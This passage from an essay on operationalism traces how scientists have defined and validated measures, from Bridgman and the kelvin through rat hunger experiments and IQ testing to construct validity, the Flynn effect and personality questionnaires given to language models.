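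Bridgman's example was the stress inside a loaded steel beam. Nobody can look at the inside of a solid, because cutting it open turns the inside into a surface, so engineers calculate the stress from the forces on the outside. Bridgman counted stress as physically real, and not just a convenient piece of mathematics, because a body under stress also shows effects that are not part of the definition of stress. It changes shape, splits light into two rays if it is transparent, and bends permanently or breaks if the load is too great. He considered a construct real if it could also be reached by operations physically distinct from those that define it. Atoms also met this test. Chemists had invented them to explain why elements combine in fixed proportions by weight, and so much independent evidence had since accumulated that Bridgman was as sure of them as of his hands and feet.

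Bridgman argued that calling the electric field real was either meaningless or a tautology. Physicists define the field at a point by placing a small charge there and dividing the force on it by the size of the charge. He reasoned that one can find out whether a field is present only by putting a charge there and seeing what happens to it, which repeats the defining operation.

The rule is a good one, but Bridgman applied it badly to the electric field. In 1875 the Scottish physicist John Kerr had found that a strong electric field makes glass split light into two rays, the same effect that Bridgman accepted as evidence of stress. Bridgman did mention optical effects, in brackets, but set them aside because they come from charges inside atoms. By that standard stress would fail as well, since electric forces between charged particles hold a solid together. Physicists also say that the field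 carries energy. A radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, and during that time its energy has left the transmitter but not yet arrived. The weakness in Bridgman's rule is that it gives no way of deciding when two operations are "physically distinct", so in practice people need a theory.

An idea can also pass the test and still be wrong. Many chemists of Wedgwood's day believed that heat was a fluid, caloric, and they could point to melted ice, warmed water and expanding metal as separate signs of it. Bridgman listed caloric among the constructs that turned out to have no physical reality. Physicists kept the quantity of heat, on which the different methods agreed. Passing the test is therefore better evidence that a quantity exists than that anyone understands what it is.

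The shrinking of clay, the expansion of platinum, the warming of water and the colour of the glow all give evidence of the temperature in a kiln, so one method can be checked against another. The figure of 21,877°F was based only on the shrinking of clay.

### The kelvin since 2019

Until 2019 the kelvin, the scientific unit of temperature, was defined as 1/273.16 of the temperature of the triple point of water, at which ice, liquid water and vapour exist together. The current definition fixes the Boltzmann constant k, which converts temperature into energy, at exactly 1.380649 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. One kelvin is the change in temperature T that changes the energy kT by 1.380649 × 10⁻²³ joules. This definition mentions neither water nor any instrument, and the International Bureau of Weights and Measures' *Mise en pratique for the definition of the kelvin in the SI* (2019) adds that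 it "does not imply any particular experiment".

Laboratories find the experiments in the rest of the document, whose French title means roughly "putting into practice". BIPM keeps such guides separate from its main brochure on units so that committees can revise them more often, according to its *Practical realization of the definition of some important units*. The committees restructured the kelvin guide in 2024 without changing the unit's definition.

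One recommended way to find the temperature T is to measure the speed of sound u in a gas and use u² = γkT/m, where m is the average mass of a molecule and γ is a ratio of heat capacities, 5/3 for a gas such as argon. At the triple point of water, sound in argon travels at about 308 metres per second. Another method is to measure the random electrical noise in a resistor. The noise has a mean square voltage of 4kTRΔf, where R is the resistance and Δf is the width of the frequency band measured. Above the melting point of silver, laboratories can measure the light from a glowing cavity and apply Planck's law.

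BIPM's committee accepts a method only if at least two independent groups have made it work and someone has compared the results with those of methods already accepted. This is close to making Bridgman's test an administrative rule. At the triple point of water, measurements using sound in a gas have confirmed those using noise in a resistor, which have an uncertainty of about four parts in a million.

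These methods are slow, so most laboratories use the International Temperature Scale of 1990, or ITS-90. It assigns temperatures to reproducible states, such as the freezing points of pure metals, and gives instructions for determining the temperatures between them. The most precise measurements rely on platinum resistance thermometers up to about 960 °C and on thermal radiation above that.

Metrologists treat the assigned temperatures as exact and will not alter them while the scale is in force, even if research shows them to be inaccurate. This comes very close to applying the strong claim. But readings on ITS-90 have their own symbol, T₉₀, as Bridgman would have wanted, and BIPM publishes the estimated differences between T₉₀ and the thermodynamic temperature T. A laboratory can therefore follow the scale exactly and still know roughly how far its readings are from T. Between 0.65 and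 1 kelvin, where ITS-90 overlaps with a separate low-temperature scale, BIPM says that the low-temperature scale is closer to T, a comparison that the strong claim rules out.

The 2019 redefinition of the kelvin also changed the status of the triple point of water. It had been 273.16 K by definition, so no experiment could have shown otherwise. It is now a measured value, with an uncertainty of a ten-thousandth of a kelvin. Norsk akkreditering, Norway's accreditation body, concedes in its *Statement concerning the redefined kelvin* that few people will notice the change. It argues that a definition "free of material and technological constraints" leaves room for better methods, especially at extreme temperatures, where Wedgwood had difficulty.

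An operationalist can fairly reply that the definition of the kelvin alone would be useless to a laboratory. But metrologists can keep the definition separate from the measurement procedures because equations link the Boltzmann constant, k, to sound, noise and light. Wedgwood had no such equations, so he could not have defined his degrees without the clay, although he and Daniell both knew that heat was more than the shrinking of clay. People who treat an AI system's score as evidence about a hidden quantity seldom have such equations either.

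## Hunger in laboratory rats and its diverging measures

Psychologists who tried to measure hunger in the 1920s and 1930s had no equations linking it to other quantities, and a rat cannot report how hungry it is. But they could record how long the rat had gone without food, how much it then ate, how fast it ran towards food and how much pain it would put up with to reach it. Operationalism, which they usually called operationism, seemed to let them use such numbers without first deciding what hunger is.

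### Why behaviourists took up operationalism

Behaviourists held that psychology should study what people and animals do, and they distrusted introspection, in which trained observers report their own sensations. Bridgman gave them an argument that carried the prestige of physics, since his formula implied that a word with no procedure attached has no meaning. Verhaegh's *Psychological operationisms at Harvard* describes an early use of this argument by the psychologist H. M. Johnson in 1930. Johnson applied it to Fechner's law, γ = k log(β/b), where β is the size of a stimulus, such as a weight or a light, b is the smallest size anyone notices, and k is a constant. Psychologists usually took γ to be the strength of the sensation, but Johnson replied that γ means only the operations that produce it. Until someone specified a separate operation for finding how strong a sensation feels, he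 argued, asking whether γ equals that strength was comparing a defined concept with an undefined one.

Skinner learned of Bridgman's book at about the same time, as a graduate student at Harvard. He had found that the amount a hungry rat eats over two hours follows the equation N = Ktⁿ, where N is the amount eaten by time t, K is a constant and n stayed between 0.67 and 0.71 across different rats and sizes of food. With n at 0.7, the rat eats about 38 per cent of the two-hour total in the first half-hour. The equation predicts how much the rat eats but has no term for hunger. In 1932 Skinner wrote down "operational definitions of all psychological concepts" as an aim for the next thirty years.

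Edwin Boring, who ran Harvard's psychological laboratory, told Skinner in 1930 that his new definition of "reflex" was "almost bizarre", but by 1934 Boring was teaching Bridgman's book in a graduate seminar. One of his students in the seminar, Stanley Smith Stevens, published two papers in 1935 that did much to spread operationalism. Stevens later proposed that all operations rest on telling things apart. He suggested that two observers who cannot agree that a man is angry may agree that he is violent, that his movements are sudden, or at least that he moved.

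Verhaegh concludes from the Harvard archives that Stevens's colleagues mostly used operationism to justify views they already held and to attack rival schools. Skinner used it against theories that built knowledge out of private sensations, while Boring and his student Douglas McGregor used it to defend the measurement of sensation as a natural science. This helps explain how psychologists who disagreed about so much could all accept the same slogan, though it does not count against the definitions.

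### Tolman's electrified grid

Edward Tolman, at Berkeley, thought that rats have purposes and wanted a scientifically respectable way to talk about them. In a 1936 paper he introduced "intervening variables", quantities that come between the conditions an experimenter sets and the behaviour he observes. His example was the demand for food. The experimenter keeps food from a rat for a certain number of hours, counts how often it crosses an electrified grid to reach food in a fixed time, and plots crossings against hours. He can then look up the demand from the hours alone and use it in other situations, such as a maze. Tolman wrote, in a passage that Green quotes, that the demand "may no longer betray itself simply and directly" there. This wording does not fit the strong claim that the demand is nothing more than the crossings, because it implies that the demand is still present in the maze.

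Tolman reported that grid crossings rose until the rat had gone 48 hours without food, stayed about level until 96 hours and then fell. He was probably describing an experiment at Columbia University, which closely matches his account. L. H. Warner published the study in 1928, and Warden (1931) reprints it in *Animal Motivation*. Warner tested 120 rats, 20 for each period without food, half of them male. Each rat had 20 minutes, and every time it crossed the grid it got a nibble of food before Warner put it back. To keep thirst and sex from affecting the result, he gave the rats water until the test began, used males that had not mated for 35 days, and tested females outside the fertile part of their cycle.

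| Days without food | Average crossings in 20 minutes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 17.6 |
| 3 | 18.2 |
| 4 | 18.1 |
| 6 | 14.1 |
| 8 | 7.9 |

Green points out that if the crossings express hunger directly, hunger does not grow between the second day and the fourth, and then begins to "relieve itself" without the rat having eaten. He calls this nonsense and says that Tolman certainly did not believe it. This reading also implies that a rat that has starved for eight days has the same demand for food as one that last ate less than two days ago, because crossings must pass the eight-day figure of 7.9 as they rise from 2.4 to 17.6.

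An operationalist can answer that "food demand" is just a name for readiness to cross the grid, which really did fall. That answer is consistent, but it gives Tolman no reason to expect the grid measurement to predict anything in a maze. For the demand to carry over from one situation to another, as he wanted, it has to be something the grid can measure inaccurately.

Green explains the fall by saying that hunger had tired the rats. Warner had suspected the same. Five rats died while he was assembling the eight-day group, and the others were visibly weak. He was tempted to say that the hunger drive was "as strong as ever" and that the rats had become less able to resist the shock.

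Warner's other counts, of how often a rat came up to the grid and turned back, with or without touching it, give this some support. After six days without food, rats approached the grid about 23 times on average and turned back 9 times. After eight days, they approached 20 times and turned back 12 times. They were still approaching nearly as often but crossing much less. But a rat that wanted the food less would also turn back more, so the counts are not proof that its hunger was undiminished. Warner could have learned more by running the starved rats over a grid with the current off, or by testing whether they also crossed less to reach water.

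Green also says that the curve levels off at 48 hours because the rats had reached the limit of their running ability, which is doubtful. They made 18 crossings in 20 minutes, while Frances Holden's rats, in an earlier Columbia study, averaged 40.3 in ten minutes after 36 hours without food. Warner attributed the plateau to averaging the sexes, since females crossed most after two days and males after four. With ten rats of each sex in a group and large differences between individuals, that sex difference could be chance. The reason for the plateau remains unclear.

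Holden's results raise a further difficulty for defining hunger by the grid. Her rats crossed most after 36 hours without food and had almost stopped crossing after the periods that gave Warner his highest counts. Her rats were 50 to 60 days old and Warner's were 185, and she also used a stronger shock, different food and a shorter test. On the strong claim, the two experimenters had measured two kinds of hunger even though both used electrified grids, so the concept fragments again. Warner assumed that there was one kind of hunger and that young rats weaken sooner.

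Other methods put the peak at different times. Dodson's rats learned a visual task fastest after 41 hours without food. Richter measured how much rats ran in a revolving drum. Of the four that had water but no food, two were most active after two days, one was most active after one day, and the fourth slowed down from the start.

### Hull's drive and Miller's overeating rats

Green suggests that a purely empirical definition of hunger could simply be the number of hours without food. Clark Hull made those hours the starting point for the most influential theory of the period. In *Principles of Behavior* (1943), he multiplied the strength of a habit by the strength of a drive to get the tendency to act, so his theory predicts that a well-trained rat with no drive does nothing. According to the article *Eating and drinking as a function of maintenance schedule*, Hull wrote drive loosely as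 a function of the hours of deprivation, D = f(h), and left the details to experiments. The article describes learning theorists as largely agreeing that a drive involves depriving the animal, measuring behaviour that varies with the deprivation and, implicitly, satisfying the animal again.

The agreement assumed that the different kinds of behaviour would rise and fall together. Suppose there are three ways to make a rat hungry and three ways to measure the result. Without an intervening variable, a psychologist needs nine separate laws to connect them. With hunger as the intervening variable, he needs only six, three relating hunger to its causes and three relating it to the measures. This simplification works only if a single number for hunger can predict all three measures, however the rat was made hungry, and an experiment can show that it cannot.

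Neal Miller, a younger colleague of Hull's at Yale, published such an experiment with Clark Bailey and James Stevenson in 1950. Damage to a small region of the hypothalamus, at the base of the brain, makes rats overeat and grow fat. When food was freely available, rats with this damage ate more than normal rats, but they ate less when they had to lift a weighted lid to reach the food. They also pressed a bar less often for food that came only now and then, ran towards food more slowly, and gave up sooner when the experimenters made the food bitter with quinine.

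The damaged rat eats more than the normal one but presses the bar less, so the two measures rank the rats' hunger in opposite orders. This couldn't happen if hunger were a single quantity and every measure went up whenever hunger did. Therefore at least one measure depends on something besides hunger, or "hunger" covers more than one thing. The damage may weaken whatever normally ends a meal, so that the rat eats for longer without wanting food more when it starts. It may also make the rat less willing to make an effort or tolerate a bad taste.

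Bridgman's caution seems better justified here than it was for length. Eating and working for food both increase as a normal rat goes without food for a day or so, but psychologists could not have predicted from this what would happen in a rat with a damaged brain. A psychologist who had kept separate labels for "amount eaten" and "work done for food" would have had nothing to retract. But he would also have had no reason to reconcile the two results, and Miller's group learned something about the brain by trying to do so. Miller later found that the measures also diverged in normal rats during longer deprivation. The amount they ate levelled off while their bar pressing and tolerance of quinine kept rising, perhaps because a rat's stomach can hold only so much.

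### Is hunger a summary or a thing?

In 1948, Kenneth MacCorquodale and Paul Meehl drew a distinction that helps to explain why psychologists responded so differently to results like these. They proposed reserving the name "intervening variable" for terms that only summarise relations between things people can observe. A "hypothetical construct" refers to something that is supposed to exist, such as a state of the rat's brain or blood, and its meaning goes beyond the observations that led someone to propose it.

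If hunger is an intervening variable, it only summarizes the measures. Miller's results then show that the summary has failed, and psychologists should replace it with two or more. If hunger is a hypothetical construct, they can go on believing in a single hunger and ask what distorted the measures. This second option is riskier, because it lets them explain away any awkward result by blaming the measure. It is safe only if they can say what went wrong and check it separately, as Warner could have checked for weakness by switching off the current.

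Tolman presented his demands as summaries but used them as if they were real states of the rat. Green argues that Tolman turned operationism "inside-out", because Bridgman wanted to replace suspect concepts with operations, whereas Tolman attached operations to them to make them acceptable. Hull departed further from Bridgman, writing that the moral of Bridgman's book was that the intervening variable "is never directly observed but is an inference". Hull misdated the book by eleven years, and Bridgman had never used the term "intervening variable".

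Skinner avoided the problem by refusing to translate everyday words. He called ordinary language "clumsy and obese" and thought Tolman was wasting his time looking for scientific equivalents of its terms. His equation for eating does not need a concept of hunger. But it describes only eating, and gives no reason to expect that a rat that eats more will press a bar less.

### Converging operations

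Wendell Garner, Harold Hake and Charles Eriksen proposed another response in 1956, which they called converging operations. When a result has several possible explanations, the experimenter adds procedures for which those explanations predict different outcomes. Suppose people need to see a vulgar word for longer than an ordinary one before they report it correctly. They may be slower to recognise it or embarrassed to say it. The experimenter can then ask them to say an ordinary word whenever they see the vulgar one, and vice versa. Embarrassment is the better explanation if the delay now occurs when they have to say the vulgar word, and slower recognition is the better explanation if it still occurs when they see it.

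Repeating a procedure or adding a similar one does not distinguish between possible causes of a result. Warner could have tested another 120 starving rats on the same grid and still not known whether they were weak or less hungry.

The psychologist R. C. Grace argued in 2001 that this method repaired operationism. He said the psychologists of the 1930s were wrong to think that a single operation was enough to define a concept, whereas Bridgman had used several. Green replied in *Operationism again* that if a concept is nothing apart from its operations, there is nothing for the operations to converge upon. Russell made the same argument about the ruler and the thermometer, and Green is right about the strong claim. The experiment on vulgar words makes sense only if recognition and embarrassment are different things before anyone measures either.

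Bickhard, in *The Tragedy of Operationalism*, criticises Grace on other grounds. Grace had written that converging operations are the only way to make potentially valid inferences about things nobody can observe, which Bickhard calls "simply false". He imagines a theory in which one mental task requires a step that another does not. The theory predicts that people will take longer over the first task and perhaps make more mistakes. Measuring times and mistakes tests the theory but does not define the step. He adds that physicists accept quarks because the theory containing them has passed many different tests, and that this theory predicts nobody will ever find a quark on its own.

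The distinction between testing a theory and defining its terms is sound, and Grace's "only" is too strong. But psychologists had no theory of hunger nearly as precise as the theory of quarks. When theory is weak, researchers have to rely more on comparing measures that could go wrong in different ways, and in practice converging operations are mostly such comparisons. Green says the two fully agree if Grace means only that experimenters should use several measures.

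### Did psychologists misuse Bridgman?

Scholars still dispute whether these practices deserve the name "operational definition" and whether psychologists understood what they were doing. Green uses anger as an example. If psychologists treat high blood pressure as a symptom of anger rather than its definition, they no longer need a separate concept of anger for each instrument. But he argues that this puts them back where they were before Bridgman, with a hidden state and some indirect measurements. They would call the best measure the one that correlates most closely with anger itself, but nobody can calculate that correlation.

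According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Feest and Grace judge the record more kindly, holding that a second generation of psychologists corrected the early mistakes. Feest adds that the basic advice to specify typical experimental conditions in which a concept applies is still useful. If such definitions are provisional, as she holds, a researcher can start investigating hunger with Tolman's grid and abandon it when it proves misleading.

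The published debates give Green some support. In a 1945 symposium in *Psychological Review*, six contributors were asked whether two different operations that define the same construct really define two constructs. Boring replied that they can define the same construct only if someone has shown that they are equivalent. Bridgman thought it was never safe to assume equivalence, and Harold Israel, a critic of the doctrine, said that operationism leads to a multiplicity of concepts. Boring nevertheless said that the symposium had strengthened his faith in operationism "immeasurably". The historian Tim Rogers reads such disagreements as legitimate differences between several operationisms. Green thinks this is too charitable and also blames "scholarly indolence", because psychologists went on ignoring objections that Bridgman himself had accepted. He took about 20 research methods textbooks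 from the shelves of two university libraries, "more or less blindly". Nineteen called operational definitions central to good science, and 17 of those said little or nothing about the problems.

Textbooks are a better guide to what psychologists said than to how they ran experiments, and on experiments Feest and Grace have the stronger case. Miller did not treat the amount eaten as the meaning of hunger, and he changed his mind about what it indicated when other measures disagreed. It is less clear that operationism deserves the credit for this. Warner published his doubts about the grid in 1928, the year after Bridgman's book and several years before operationism became a movement in psychology. Warden, who supervised the project, defined the hunger drive as a tendency to approach food after starvation and said this implied nothing about what the rat felt, yet he also worried whether he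 had isolated that drive from others.

Green is right that an indirect measure is not an operational definition in Bridgman's original sense. But his objection that nobody can correlate a measure with anger itself would apply equally to measuring a kiln's temperature, where no instrument gave direct access to the heat either. Daniell could still show that Wedgwood's figure for the melting point of silver was wrong, because he knew other effects of heat. Psychologists knew much less about the effects of hunger, and some of what they knew came from having been hungry. Tolman admitted near the end of his career that his intervening variables had come mainly from his "own phenomenology", meaning his own experience.

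## Intelligence defined as what the tests test

Psychologists were testing intelligence before they agreed on what it was. The US Army tested about 1.7 million recruits during the First World War and reported an average "mental age" of about fourteen, which alarmed the public. The journalist Walter Lippmann (1922), in *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, warned that because intelligence tests give numerical results, people easily mistake them for measures like a foot rule. Unlike intelligence, he wrote, length and weight are qualities that people have learned to isolate, whether in soldiers, bricks or chlorine molecules.

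In 1923 Edwin Boring, who later taught Bridgman's book to his Harvard seminar, defended the tests in the same magazine, *The New Republic*. He wrote in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* that "intelligence is what the tests test", but he called this a narrow definition to use "at the start" and "until further scientific observation allows us to extend the definition". People usually quote the remark without these qualifications. He also regretted that psychologists had not chosen a technical term, since the ordinary meaning of "intelligence" is much broader. Boring was making only the weak claim, four years before Bridgman's book.

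Boring also did not think the tests covered everything the mind can do. He mentioned competent army surgeons who had scored low, and said nobody doubted their value. He would not count a rat's success in a maze as intelligence unless correlations established a connection between the two. He also thought nobody had yet settled whether intelligence is inherited.

Boring wrote that no test of pure intelligence exists. The typical test was a set of smaller tests, of arithmetic or verbal reasoning for example, whose scores rose and fell together, but only loosely. He explained this by saying that each smaller test measures a common factor, intelligence, plus a special ability of its own, and that the special abilities roughly cancel out in the total. If intelligence were the test score by definition, every intelligence test would be a test of pure intelligence. Verhaegh calls the article "proto-operationist"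 and says that Boring equated intelligence with the operations used to measure it, but this fits the slogan better than the rest of the article.

In one place, though, Boring did use the definition to dismiss a criticism. Some critics said timed tests were unfair to people who work slowly and accurately. He replied that intelligence is like power in physics, the work done in a given time, so a slow worker has less of it. But the tests were timed because psychologists had chosen to time them. Boring needed outside evidence that speed is part of intelligence, for example that timed scores predict success in other things better than untimed ones, and he gave none.

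### How to improve a test

Boring organised the 1945 *Psychological Review* symposium, whose contributors had to explain what it could mean to improve a test "if there are no criteria outside the chosen test method". Green's table of the answers records a reply from only three of the six.

Boring answered that one improves a test by establishing its equivalence to something else. This explains how a twenty-minute test can improve on a two-hour one if it ranks people in nearly the same order. It doesn't explain how a new test could be better because it disagrees with the old one. For that, the "something else" has to be a further standard, such as success at school, which is a criterion outside the test.

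Bridgman said that the first definition only begins a process of "spiral approximation". The phrase suggests that there is something to approximate, contrary to the strong claim. But he may have meant only that each version is more useful than the last, since he told the same symposium that he preferred to call operations "useful" or "non-useful" rather than good or bad.

Herbert Feigl, a philosopher from the Vienna Circle who had spent a sabbatical with Bridgman in 1930, described the first definition as the start of a "long labor of adjustment and redefinition". Asked when two operations define the same construct, he said that the rules of equivalence come from established empirical laws. Together, these replies give the best of the three answers, which is that a psychologist should revise a test so that its scores enter into more laws, and more exact ones. But then the concept persists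 when the procedure changes, so the procedure can't have been its whole meaning. Feigl could accept this easily because he denied that every legitimate scientific definition is operational, whereas Boring and Bridgman both affirmed it.

### A measure that cannot be wrong

Gillies's argument that a defining procedure is valid by convention explains why the question was so awkward. If "intelligence" means the score on a particular test, that test can't fail to measure it, whatever the questions are. If psychologists had defined intelligence as strength of grip, a grip test would be valid, and no research could count for or against its validity. In *Fictionalism, Functionalism and Factor Analysis*, a paper from the 1970s, the philosopher Ned Block criticised defenders of IQ tests who avoid asking whether the tests measure intelligence by defining the word as whatever they measure.

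An operationalist can reply that conventions are often harmless, as with the temperatures ITS-90 assigns to its fixed points. But metrologists can compare those values with thermodynamic temperature, which is defined independently of the scale.

A better reply is that psychologists can judge a test by what it predicts. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) quotes the psychologist Anne Anastasi as saying that it is "pure speculation" to claim that a test measures anything beyond a specific criterion. An employer hiring typists, for example, may use a short test and check the scores against their speed on the job. The scores may predict speed well or badly, and if speed is all the employer wants, there is nothing more to ask about the test. Gillies's argument still applies to the criterion, but this is not a problem, because the employer wants speed for its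 own sake. Hardly anyone wants an IQ score for its own sake, so with intelligence one can always ask whether the criterion is the right one.

In *Intelligence From the Standpoint of a (Pragmatic) Behaviorist*, Humphreys (1994) gave a nearly operational definition of intelligence as the size of a person's intellectual repertoire at a given time. A consensus of researchers decides what counts as intellectual. Under this definition, a test can be wrong because it may sample the repertoire badly. But the consensus can't be wrong about what belongs in the repertoire, so the definition still rests on a convention, set by researchers rather than by the test.

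Coaching gives a practical check on Gillies's argument. If a pupil practises a test's question types for six months and gains ten points, he has followed the procedure correctly, so a strict operationalist has to say that the pupil is now more intelligent. Cronbach and Meehl cite a distinction that most people would find more sensible. If the coaching also improves the pupil's schoolwork, the test correctly registered a change. If it improves only his test-taking, the test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning.

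### A network of laws

Cronbach and Meehl wrote their paper after serving on a committee that advised the American Psychological Association on what publishers should investigate before releasing a test. Predictive validity, as in the case of the typists, requires a criterion, and content validity requires a defined body of material, such as a spelling syllabus, that the test can sample. They proposed construct validity for cases where psychologists accept neither a criterion nor a body of material as an adequate definition of the quality they want to measure.

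On their account, a construct gets its meaning from a "nomological network", a system of laws that may relate observable things to each other, constructs to observable things, or constructs to each other. At least some of the laws must involve something observable. Learning more about a construct means adding laws or making them more exact. A test measures the construct to the extent that its scores fit the network's laws.

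They imagine a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat on hearing that they have failed an exam. (A correlation of 1 means a perfect linear relation, and 0 means none.) The test may measure either proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Further studies then find correlations of 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the students are, 0.55 with how much painful electric shocks impair their thinking, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. The test has almost no correlation with social class or vocational aims. Anxiety explains this pattern, but ambition would not.

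The network also allows people to trust a measure over the standard that first justified it, an effect they called "bootstraps". People first accepted the thermometer because it roughly agreed with their sense of touch, and now they correct their sense of touch by the thermometer. Psychologists first valued Alfred Binet's intelligence test because it agreed with schoolteachers' judgements. By 1955, if three teachers complained that a child with an IQ of 135 was stupid, psychologists would trust the test and ask what had distorted the teachers' judgement or the child's work.

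People had good reason to trust thermometers because melting points came out the same every time, the pressure of a gas rose almost in a straight line with the reading, and a theory of moving molecules eventually explained why mercury expands. Nothing comparable explains why an IQ test should be right about a child whom three teachers call stupid. Akbay, in *Psychometric Intelligence Research*, argues that intelligence testing in the twentieth century was "degenerate bootstrapping", in which psychologists defined, measured and explained intelligence in a closed circuit. The charge goes too far if it means that test scores are unrelated to anything outside that circuit, since they predict school marks fairly well, but prediction alone does not establish what the scores measure.

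Cronbach and Meehl knew that psychological networks were vague. They wrote that we will be able to say what anxiety is when we know all the laws involving it. They admitted that when two tests of one construct disagree, the disagreement alone does not show whether the fault lies in one test, the other, or the idea of the construct. They held that a claim to measure something must be abandoned after "recurrent negative results", but gave no rule for how many.

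### Two traits by two methods

In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a check that needs much less theory: measure several traits by several methods and compare all the correlations. They pointed out that any score reflects both a trait and a method of measuring it, so two questionnaires may agree merely because both are questionnaires. Converging operations, proposed three years earlier, had addressed a similar problem in experiments. The smallest version of Campbell and Fiske's check uses two traits and two methods. The invented figures in this table are for students who fill in a questionnaire about themselves and are also rated by their friends.

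| | Sociability, questionnaire | Diligence, questionnaire | Sociability, friends | Diligence, friends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sociability, questionnaire** | (0.85) | | | |
| **Diligence, questionnaire** | 0.30 | (0.80) | | |
| **Sociability, friends** | 0.55 | 0.12 | (0.75) | |
| **Diligence, friends** | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.35 | (0.78) |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities, which show how consistently each measure agrees with itself. The correlations of 0.55 and 0.50 are between measures of the same trait by different methods. They should be well above zero, which Campbell and Fiske called convergent validity. For discriminant validity, they should also exceed the 0.12 and 0.10 between different traits measured by different methods, and the 0.30 and 0.35 between different traits measured by the same method. The invented measures meet both requirements. The gap between 0.30 and about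 0.10 suggests that the questionnaire itself raises the correlation, perhaps because people tend to describe themselves kindly.

Suppose the questionnaire's correlations with friends' ratings fell from 0.55 and 0.50 to 0.15, and the correlation between its two scales rose from 0.30 to 0.80, about the highest their reliabilities allow. The questionnaire would be as reliable as before, but it would have little to do with what friends see, and its two scales would measure nearly the same thing. A strict operationalist can report every number in both tables, but for him the four measures define four concepts, and he has no reason to expect any two of them to correlate more than the others.

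The check can fail if the methods share an error. For example, a student's friends may have based their opinion of her diligence on what she says about herself.

### Causes and uses

In 2004 Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden argued that psychologists had made validity far too complicated. On their definition, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A mercury thermometer is a valid measure of temperature because heat makes mercury expand. Correlation is not enough for validity. Among primary school children, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age, but shoe size is not a valid measure of vocabulary because vocabulary doesn't affect it.

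This account is the furthest from the strong claim, because it places the attribute entirely outside the test, and it is also hard to satisfy. Boring's common factor would qualify if it were a real feature of people that made them do better or worse on all the smaller tests. But in 2006 Han van der Maas and colleagues showed that the same correlations between tests could arise without it. If separate abilities help each other to grow, as a good memory helps a child to learn words and words help him to reason, all the abilities will correlate even though no single factor causes them. An IQ test would then predict just as well but would not be a valid test of general intelligence in Borsboom's sense.

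Uher (2025), in *Statistics is not measurement*, warns that psychologists often use statistics to extract a factor from people's answers and then treat it as a cause inside the person. She thinks Borsboom confuses model with reality when he demands that variables have "a serious ontological status." The warning is sound, but it applies better to people who infer the cause from the correlations than to Borsboom's definition, which requires psychologists to establish the cause separately.

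Samuel Messick argued in an influential 1989 chapter that validity belongs to the conclusions people draw from test scores and the actions they take on them, and that it depends on both evidence and theory. An English vocabulary test may be a good way to decide which newly arrived immigrant children need English lessons but a, poor measure of how bright they are. Messick also included the social consequences of testing, but he counted a bad consequence against validity only when it came from a flaw in the measurement, such as leaving out part of the construct or letting something irrelevant affect the scores.

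Borsboom and his colleagues objected that this mixes up two questions, since a thermometer does not stop measuring temperature when someone makes a foolish decision with it. They are right about what "validity" should mean, but a school deciding what to do with a score also needs an answer to Messick's question.

### Rising IQ scores

Test publishers give each new edition of an IQ test to a sample of the population and set the sample's average at 100. In 1984 James Flynn, a political scientist in New Zealand, compared dozens of studies in which the same people had taken an older and a newer test. They usually scored higher on the older one, because it measured them against an earlier sample that had done worse. Flynn calculated that the average for white Americans had risen by nearly 14 points between 1932 and 1978, or about three points a decade. In 1987 he reported gains in fourteen countries,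 including about 20 points in thirty years among Dutch conscripts on a test of abstract patterns. Boring had written that no man can add ten per cent to his IQ "by taking thought", but the American and Dutch averages had both risen by more than that.

A strict operationalist must say which operation defines intelligence before saying whether it rose. If intelligence is the number of correct answers on a fixed test, people became far more intelligent, and to doubt this is to misunderstand the word. If it is IQ on the current edition, the average is 100 in every generation, so average intelligence can't rise. If each edition defines its own concept, scores of 100 in 1932 and 1978 refer to different quantities, although researchers can convert between them by giving both editions to the same people.

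Each answer is consistent, and together they describe the facts correctly. But Flynn questioned whether the tests measure intelligence, which a strict operationalist can't do. By the norms of 1982, the average Dutch conscript of 1952 would have had an IQ of about 80. Flynn thought that a real gain that large would have produced a flowering of genius, and nobody had noticed one. He concluded in 1987 that the tests measure something only weakly linked to intelligence.

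Flynn later changed how he put the question. Between 1947 and 2002, American children gained about 24 points on questions asking what two things, such as dogs and rabbits, have in common, but only a few points on vocabulary and arithmetic. Flynn suggested that modern schooling and work had taught people to classify things and to reason about hypothetical cases, which had been less useful to their great-grandparents. He thought it more informative to say which skills had improved than to argue about whether people had become more intelligent. This is good operational advice, of the weak kind, because the total score had hidden several different changes.

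On Borsboom's account, the important question is whether the same attribute caused both the differences within a generation and the rise between generations. In 2004 Jelte Wicherts and colleagues tested this on several sets of scores. If only the common factor had risen, two people from different generations with the same level of it should have the same expected score on each part of the test. This did not hold, so growth in the common factor could not fully explain the gains. The tests may still compare classmates reasonably well, because classmates grew up at the same time and the influences that separate one generation from the next mostly affect them all.

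The rise in IQ scores can change which uses of a score are safe. In 2002 the US Supreme Court barred the execution of people with intellectual disabilities, and many states look for an IQ of about 70 or below. At three points a decade, a defendant who takes a test with twenty-year-old norms will score about six points higher than on a newly normed one. The older test may still rank defendants accurately, but comparing its scores with a fixed cutoff of 70 would be an invalid use in Messick's sense.

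### Personality tests for language models

Many psychologists describe human personality by five broad traits, known as the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. People rate how well each statement in a questionnaire describes them, and the ratings add up to a score on each trait. Researchers have increasingly given the same questionnaires to large language models, AI systems that produce text, and used the scores to describe and compare the models.

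In *Personality Without Persons*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) used construct validity methods to examine this practice. They first assessed whether the statements in five questionnaires were appropriate for language models. The original statements were not appropriate enough, but adapted versions could be. The researchers then gave the best questionnaire to 244 models from 49 families.

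Differences between models accounted for only 3 per cent of the total variance in scores. This alone does not prove that the questionnaire is invalid, because accurate measurements of bricks from one factory would also vary little. Developers train many models on similar text to be similar kinds of assistant, so the models may really be alike.

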